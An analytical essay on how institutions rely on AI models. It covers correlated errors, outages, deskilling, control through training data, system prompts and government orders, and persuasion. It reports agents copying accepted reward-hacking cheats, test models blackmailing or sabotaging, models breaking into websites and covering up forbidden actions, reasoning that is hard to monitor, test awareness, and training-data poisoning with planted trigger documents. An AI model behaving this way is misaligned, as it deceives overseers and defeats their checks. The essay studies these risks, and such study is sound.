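A model can also answer a question correctly one day and incorrectly the next. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Google researchers, measures this with 544 easy questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8 per cent when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. Some of the smaller models did far worse.

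Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one model had already failed, so it overstates how often models fail everyday questions. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, which matters more to offices that process photographs and floor plans than to those that process typed letters. Google reports significant progress on the test over six months.

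Small error rates compound when an agent takes many steps. If each step is right 97 per cent of the time and errors are independent, the agent will complete a ten-step task without error about 74 per cent of the time (0.97¹⁰). A manager who tried each step once would probably see no errors and think the system was reliable.

An inconsistent error is easier to catch than a consistent one, because asking the model again can expose it. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models made rough estimates of unknown quantities. On three of four data sets, the errors in one model's repeated estimates had a correlation of about 0.9, so averaging its answers would remove little of the error. Between different models the correlation was closer to 0.6, so asking a second model is more useful than asking the same one again, though their errors are still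 far from independent.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

In the cases above, each model made its mistakes separately, even when several made the same ones. Agents that read one another's work can also copy mistakes. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with programming problems. Each problem included a faulty test that any correct program would fail. Agents had instructions not to write code to fit the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not finish the task.

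Of the agents working alone, 7 per cent cheated. Other agents could open a shared record of their teammates' programs, in which software had labelled each one accepted or rejected. Of those that saw a teammate's cheating program labelled as accepted, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

Detecting cheats did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but the cheats stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw them still cheated. A line saying that an audit had reversed an earlier acceptance reduced copying from 96 to 68 per cent. Warnings worked less well once the system had accepted a cheat. After an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 82 per cent of agents copied a cheat that had already been accepted, compared with 20 per cent for a cheat with no label. An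 accepted cheat works a little like a bad precedent, because later objections have to overcome the approval as well as the error.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. On one problem, the share of cheats rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds, but it stayed at 12 per cent when honest agents posted warnings. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 submissions was a cheat, so cheating doesn't always spread from a planted cheater.

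The results may not carry over to other work. Every task was a programming problem that honest agents could not pass, and most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. However, Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than an OpenAI model did. People also cheat when they face impossible targets, as Chinese provincial officials did with growth statistics.

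After seeing a cheat accepted, agents cheated on a new problem in the same conversation 70 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent otherwise. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap shrank to 39 per cent against 32. This suggests that designers of such systems may be able to limit bad habits by replacing agents, which is far easier than replacing a department.

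### When the service stops

Several leading chatbots, including Claude, ChatGPT and Grok, had problems on the morning of 3 September 2026. Claude slowed sharply at 9:23 a.m. New York time and ChatGPT became unstable at 10:43, according to Monitor's *Trenutek, ko so obstali ChatGPT, Claude, Grok in Gemini* (2026). Anthropic installed its fix at 12:16 p.m. and OpenAI had fully repaired ChatGPT by 12:55, so the two disruptions overlapped for about an hour and a half. It was ChatGPT's second outage that week, as Rigsby notes in *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Hit by Widespread AI Outages*.

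Gemini was probably much less affected than ChatGPT. Nearly 38,000 Americans reported problems with ChatGPT, while reports about Gemini peaked at around 435, according to Gândul's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini și Grok au avut probleme*. Some of the Gemini reports could have come from people who had just switched to it.

Mathrubhumi reported that users lost access to chat, programming tools and other software that calls on the models. Some businesses keep accounts with several AI companies as a fallback, but Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, pointed out that switching does little when several services fail at once. News reports from the time don't establish a common cause and include little about what people did instead, though Monitor remarked that the world, surprisingly, did not stop. A few hours without AI evidently caused most people little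 more than inconvenience, but a week-long outage might have had different effects.

When Claude failed on 2 June 2026, programmers lost their coding assistant, and companies whose systems relied on the model got error messages. Thoughtworks (2026), a software consultancy, describes jokes about engineers having to "actually write code" again. They could fall back on this because they had learned to program before the assistant existed.

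Competing services can depend on the same company without their users knowing. In November 2025 a fault at Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for a large share of the world's websites, cut many people off from both ChatGPT and Claude for several hours. Both models were working, but an oversized configuration file had crashed Cloudflare's software.

A second service gives less protection against outages if it shares a supplier with the first. If two services are each down 1 per cent of the time, independently, both are down at once for about 53 minutes a year. If half of each one's downtime comes from a shared supplier, both are down at once for at least 44 hours a year. Companies often buy a second service without asking who supplies it.

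Broadband Breakfast's *Ookla* (2026) reports that leading AI services had 51 major disruption days in the first quarter of 2026, up from six a year earlier. A day counted if complaints in the United States exceeded ten times a service's normal level. Claude alone accounted for 39 of the 51, so a customer with a second supplier could have worked around most of them. A supplier can also cut off a customer deliberately, which better engineering cannot prevent.

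### Skills that staff stop using

Going back to the old way of working requires people who still know how. The best-known evidence that AI can erode such skills comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients during the three months before its introduction and in 22.4 per cent during the three months after. The confidence interval for this drop of 6 percentage points ran from 1.6 to 10.5 points.

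The result is worrying because these were experienced doctors and three months is a short time. But the study compared different patients before and after the AI was introduced, and did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without it. The centres also did far more colonoscopies in the second period (1,382, up from 795), so haste or tiredness could explain part of the drop. Even with the AI's help, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of patients, a smaller share than they had found unaided in the first period. If the AI helps at all, this suggests that something besides lost skill had changed, such as the workload or the mix of patients.

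*Intellectual Debt After Generative AI* (O'Sullivan, 2026) describes a smaller 2025 study that recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays. Those who used ChatGPT had weaker connectivity between brain regions and remembered less of what they had produced. Some also had weaker connectivity when they later wrote without it. But brain connectivity doesn't measure writing ability, and people often remember less of what they know they can look up.

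O'Sullivan is more concerned that essays and reports no longer show that their writers understand the subject. This is a practical problem for any institution that expects its staff to take over when AI fails. If an analyst writes her reports with AI, her manager can't tell from reading them whether she could write one during an outage. One office can also lose its skills long before a whole profession reaches knowledge collapse.

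Some lost skills don't matter. Few accountants can now add long columns of figures as fast as their predecessors did, but they would need to only if their calculators all failed at once, which rarely happens. The ability to notice a wrong answer still matters, because an institution needs it every day the system is running.

### People as the baseline

Human institutions had shared errors long before AI. For decades most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid. In the 1980s Barry Marshall and Robin Warren argued that a bacterium caused most of them, but they took years to persuade the profession. A patient who asked nine doctors in 1975 would probably have got the same wrong answer from all of them. Language models may have inherited some of their errors from people. Spiro found that human forecasters' errors before ChatGPT varied by topic in much the same way as the models'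 errors do, although the comparison covered only five topics.

People may make different errors simply because they are inconsistent. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) cites a study in which 28 graders of computing work, using the same marking guide, hardly agreed with one another and were inconsistent when they re-marked their own work. In a British medical exam, differences in examiners' strictness alone changed about one in 25 pass-or-fail results. Such errors would average out over nine examiners, but a student with only one examiner gets the full effect. For that student, a consistent model could be an improvement even if it makes the same mistakes everywhere.

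Nobody had to plan for the variety among doctors. Marshall and Warren could disagree with their colleagues because they had separate training, patients and laboratories. An institution that moves its work to two or three models has to provide that variety deliberately.

### What institutions can keep in reserve

A second model is the cheapest backup, but it is less useful if it makes the same mistakes as the first. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models as judges of other models' answers. On one set of questions, errors by leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as for two Gemini models. The correlation was only 0.07 between a leading model and an open-weight one, which anyone can download and run. But adding weaker judges does not always improve a majority vote, because they make more mistakes.

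An institution can send cases on which the two models disagree to a person, rather than giving the second model a vote. If the models disagree on 5 per cent of 10,000 claims, staff have 500 to examine. This won't catch cases where both models make the same mistake, so staff would also have to check a random sample of the claims on which the models agree.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a software engineering experiment in which a vote among three AI-written versions of a program cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. In another experiment, combining models improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the models' errors had been independent.

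Offline or paper copies of official records guard against wider computer failures, but even a perfect copy of the land register doesn't help if every conveyancer's software misreads the same clause.

Trained staff protect against the most kinds of failure, since they can spot a shared error, stop a bad practice from spreading and carry on during an outage. They are also the most expensive reserve, and they need regular practice. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to have their pilots fly by hand more often, after finding that continuous use of the autopilot could leave them less able to take over quickly. A court or a tax office could similarly have its staff decide some real cases without AI every month and compare the results.

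## Who controls what the models say

An office gains little from keeping a second AI model in reserve if one company or government can change both models' answers. It can do so through five things: the training text, later training toward chosen values, the instructions that accompany every conversation, the documents the model retrieves, and access to the model itself. Owners and governments both use these, sometimes against each other. Whether the models escape the control of both is a separate question, because a model that its owner can't steer doesn't necessarily have aims of its own.

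### What goes into the training text

Developers choose which text to collect, but other people wrote most of it. A government that controls its country's newspapers can therefore affect models built abroad without contacting the companies that build them. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) investigated this in six studies, published as *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*. They found that models' answers in the languages of countries with little media freedom were more favourable to governments than their answers in the languages of countries with more.

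That is only a correlation, so the researchers looked more closely at China. They found news scripted or curated by the Chinese state in datasets used to train models. When they trained an open-weight model further on such material, its answers about China's leaders and institutions became more favourable. The researchers admit in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US based LLMs* that none of the studies proves the claim alone. Together, the studies make it likely. However, companies keep their training data secret, so nobody outside can measure how much state media a commercial model has learned from.

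Someone who reads a state newspaper can see its name, but models "separate the message from the messenger", as Brandon Stewart, one of the researchers, told the Princeton School of Public and International Affairs (2026). When a well-informed assistant repeats a government's account of a protest, the account can look like neutral background.

Individuals can also plant pages in training data. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 planted documents could make a model produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a certain phrase. The number hardly depended on the model's size. But it is much simpler to train a model to produce gibberish after a phrase than to express a political opinion, so the experiment doesn't show that a few hundred pages could change a model's answers about a war.

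### Training toward set values

In the next stage, the company trains the model to answer as the company wants or as a government requires. Farrell and Shalizi give the example of Chinese models such as DeepSeek's, which are trained to avoid direct answers about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, though this training doesn't always work. Chinese rules in force since 2023 require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values".

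Anthropic wrote its aims for Claude in a constitution, which it published in January 2026. Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, describe it as a 20,000-word document that the company uses in supervised learning, where the model imitates good answers, and in reinforcement learning, where it receives rewards for them. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* states that the document directly shapes Claude's behaviour but that the model may not always live up to it.

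The wording of a model's constitution can strongly affect the model's values. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), models were trained first on texts discussing such a document, then on examples of good behaviour. Two models given identical examples could still end up with different values if the earlier texts discussed different documents. Anyone can compare Claude's answers with its published constitution, which would be impossible with a secret list of forbidden topics, but only Anthropic can amend the constitution.

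### Instructions and retrieved pages

Training takes weeks or months, but a company can change a chatbot's standing instructions in minutes. The company's software places these instructions, called the system prompt, before each conversation, usually out of the user's sight.

On 14 May 2025, Elon Musk's chatbot Grok began answering questions about baseball and other unrelated subjects with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. Its maker, xAI, said someone had changed the system prompt without authorisation early that morning to make Grok give a particular response on a political topic. The company never named the person. It promised to prevent employees from changing the prompt without review and began publishing Grok's prompts.

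Users noticed within hours because the remarks were so out of place. A change that only affected answers to questions about South Africa might have gone unnoticed for much longer. Quick changes to a model's instructions can also have unintended effects. In July 2025 xAI instructed Grok not to worry about offending people, and it produced antisemitic posts and praised Hitler. The company apologised.

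Retrieval lets outsiders influence answers without changing the model. The company decides which sites the search covers and how it ranks them, and publishers compete to appear in the results. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, republishes Russian state claims in dozens of languages. In March 2025 the ratings company NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from the network about a third of the time.

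Maxim Alyukov and colleagues found far less of this when they tested four chatbots later that year. Only 5 per cent of answers repeated disinformation, and 8 per cent referred to the network's sites, mostly on subjects that reliable outlets had hardly covered. NewsGuard had built its questions around false claims it already knew the network was spreading, and it sells its data to AI companies. The lower figure is probably closer to what ordinary users see. The study also suggests a remedy that has little to do with AI, which is to publish accurate accounts of the neglected subjects.

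### Withdrawing a model

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block every foreign national, inside or outside the US, from using its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic said it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone, as News Ghana's *US Order Forces Anthropic to Shut Two AI Models* (2026) reports. Anthropic's older models stayed online.

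Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, and it called the flaw too narrow to justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping U.S. order* (2026), the government had never before restricted foreign access to an American company's leading models so broadly. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the rival company Cohere, called the order "a massive wake-up call" for anyone who had hoped that the United States would not use this power. He has a commercial reason to encourage that worry, but the order shows that the government was willing to use the power.

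The government first restored access to Mythos for around 100 organisations that run critical infrastructure. On 30 June it lifted the remaining controls, and access began to return the next day. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) quotes a report that the commerce secretary lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks. Control over access gave the government a way to influence how Anthropic runs its models, although it played no part in training them.

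Owners can refuse governments too. Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon insisted on access for all lawful purposes. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, a label it normally reserves for contractors with ties to foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued. One judge blocked a wider ban on government use of Claude, but an appeals court declined to suspend the designation.

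Courts could settle such disputes more easily if the rules were written down. Sriram Krishnan, then leaving his post as a White House adviser, said that President Trump would never set up a formal licensing system for AI. Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *AI #176 Part 2* that this leaves companies with an opaque process that depends on the administration's whims. A licence can be slow and expensive, but it usually comes with published criteria and a right of appeal, neither of which Anthropic's customers had in June 2026.

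### An oracle for officials

Governments can also use models to guide their own staff. Large organisations rely on very general statements of purpose, and junior officials have to work out what these require of them. Farrell and Shalizi suggest that a model could become an ideological oracle, answering questions that policymakers never thought about. Their example is "dual circulation", China's strategy of relying more on domestic demand while continuing to trade. A model could explain in detail how the strategy applies to factories that make ball bearings, even if no senior official had considered them. The Pentagon's research chief similarly wants its employees to use AI agents to check proposed actions against the national defence strategy.

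The same oracle can mislead the government that relies on it. A model trained to avoid awkward subjects and fit everything else into the official account will produce smooth reports that omit problems. Farrell and Shalizi compare this with Maoist China, where provincial statistics exaggerated the harvests. The central authorities took grain based on those figures, and more than 30 million people starved.

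If a government tried to avoid this by giving only its leaders an uncensored model, that model would still have to rely on reports from below. In Mao's China, local officials had strong reasons to exaggerate harvests, and an uncensored model given only their figures would have shown plenty of grain. The censored model everyone else uses can also keep a well-meaning official from seeing the problem in the first place.

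Local officials often know that a policy makes no sense in their district and quietly adapt it, which is harder when a model gives everyone the same answer. But if the answers vary with the wording of the question, officials can shop for the one they want, as lawyers can. Farrell and Shalizi don't think better engineering can remove this trade-off, since more uniform answers leave less room for local knowledge.

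### How far training carries over

Control through training depends on whether what a model learns carries over to situations the training didn't cover. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this at Anthropic with fictional dilemmas in which an AI could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime to reach its goal. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in 22 per cent of the trials.

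The first approach was to train the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations, which reduced misbehaviour only to 15 per cent. When the AI in the examples also discussed its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and with nearly three times as much of this material it fell to about 1 per cent.

Training the model to give people good advice about their ethical dilemmas worked just as well with one twenty-eighth as much text. This text looked much less like the test, because a person faced the choice and the AI only gave advice. The model trained on it also did better in a broader audit. Training on close copies of the test had raised the test score without improving results in separate audits, so it could have hidden the problem from anyone who looked only at the score.

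An owner who wants to steer what a model says about politics can train it on thousands of approved answers, but the model may depart from them when a question is unlike those it was trained on. Teaching it the reasons behind the answers works better. That method is available to a censor as well as to a company that wants an honest assistant. Nobody has published a comparable test of these methods on political propaganda.

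Anthropic's researchers differ somewhat in emphasis on how well alignment training works. Kutasov and colleagues report that their methods improved every main Claude model from Opus 4.5 onwards, though they could not rule out harmful behaviour that their tests missed. Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both accounts could be right if training generalizes well from a few carefully built datasets but not from most.

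Gao and Wolitzky (2026) ask in *Training for Alignment* how an owner should train a chatbot when the training only partly carries over to other questions. In an invented example in the spirit of their model, a chatbot is 10 points too favourable to its maker. Training makes it match the examples on the trained questions and moves it halfway toward them on all others. Neutral examples leave it neutral on the trained questions and 5 points too favourable on the others. Examples that are 2 points too harsh leave it 2 points too harsh on the trained questions and 4 points too favourable on the others. If there are equally many questions of each kind and the harm grows with the square of the error, the harsh examples do less harm overall, because 2² + 4² is 20, while 0² + 5² is 25.

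An owner may therefore do best by over-correcting the model's leanings, but only if she knows how the model will respond. Gao and Wolitzky find that a model whose leanings are easier to change can be worse for its owner when she doesn't know how they might change.

Companies often use one model to judge whether another has broken the rules. *Aligning Judge Models to be Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) found that these judges become more lenient as the list of rules grows. In one case, a chatbot told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a 10-year-old and didn't suggest seeing a doctor. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it checked the answer against a single rule on regulated advice, but found none when it was given OpenAI's whole rulebook, which included that rule. Asking the judge to reason in a structured way did not reliably help, but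 clearer rules and extra training did.

All this partly supports Farrell and Shalizi's prediction that opaque models will be hard to control precisely, but a censor can manage with a model that usually avoids discussing Tiananmen.

### When models break the rules

Owners' control over their models is imprecise, and models sometimes act against instructions. Since July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have reported that models under test did things their developers had not planned or had forbidden. Some got onto the internet and broke into websites, without serious consequences so far, according to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d'IA*. Lindsey adds that some systems, including Claude, have tried to cover up forbidden actions.

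Developers often look for such behaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Lindsey warns that this method may become less useful. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. His team is therefore working on ways to directly inspect the activity inside the network.

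Tests can also mislead because a model may recognise that it is being tested. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that often reason about what a test is looking for heeded warnings less often in tests than in comparable real use. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use, so the tests remain useful for comparing models.

These incidents are good evidence that owners don't fully control their agents, but weak evidence that models slant their answers to the public for purposes of their own. That would require a consistent aim across millions of separate conversations. According to the gradual disempowerment argument, people could also lose influence by leaving more decisions to AI systems, even if the models have no such aim.

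### How much a model can persuade

Control over answers matters more if the answers change people's minds. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025, reports the largest experiment so far. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 British adults discuss politics with 19 language models, across 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of people whom no model had tried to persuade.

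The average shift was 9.4 points toward the model's side. A model set up to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 15.9 points, or 26.1 among those who initially disagreed. These are large effects for political messages, which often move people by only a few points. In one part of the study, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained a month later.

Giving a model information about the individual user increased its persuasive effect by less than a percentage point. Training a model to persuade raised the effect by up to 51 per cent. Instructions raised it by up to 27 per cent, and the most effective instruction was to fill answers with facts and evidence. The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A small open-weight model trained to persuade could match a much larger commercial one, so big companies are not the only ones able to build persuasive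 models.

The participants were paid and stayed in the conversation, whereas a voter at home can leave the chat. Rival campaigns may also cancel each other out, as they often do with advertising, but they can't if everyone gets political answers from one assistant whose owner has quietly changed its instructions.

### Regulators, founders and downloads

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, order changes and, if necessary, restrict the model or have it withdrawn from the European market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

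The Act doesn't tell companies which political views a model may express. It requires a public summary of the training content, which provides some of the openness that Waight and colleagues want, though a summary won't show how much weight a particular newspaper had. Providers of the most capable models also have to assess and reduce serious risks, and the EU's voluntary code of practice counts harmful manipulation among them. The regulator might never notice an altered system prompt that made answers slightly more favourable to one party. The power to withdraw a dangerous model could also be used to pressure the provider of an inconvenient one, so independent courts are as important as the regulator.

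Anthropic's governance structure mainly limits the power of its investors. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold the company's stock, elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, the seven co-founders have 50.1 per cent of the votes through a single share held by a company of theirs, as Fortune reported in October 2026 when Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. Outside shareholders therefore can't force the company to rewrite Claude's constitution for profit. Users can't vote on the constitution either, and if the founders and the trust agreed on a bad change, no one else inside the company could outvote them. The structure also didn't protect against the order of June 2026.

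Open-weight models let people avoid some of these forms of control. Anyone who downloads the weights can write their own system prompt, choose their own sources and keep using the model after its maker or a government withdraws it. Farrell and Shalizi expect power to be less centralised if small, cheap models can do much of what large ones do. But a downloaded model retains what it learned from its training text, including any state media, and most people will keep using services run by others.

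The effects of later training can be undone. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's open-weight model R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on about 300 subjects censored in China. The retrained model answers questions about Tiananmen. Perplexity's experts chose the subjects and the company's training set the new answers, so users of R1 1776 rely on Perplexity's judgement instead of DeepSeek's. Anyone with enough computing power can retrain the model on other subjects, as easily to spread propaganda as to remove censorship.
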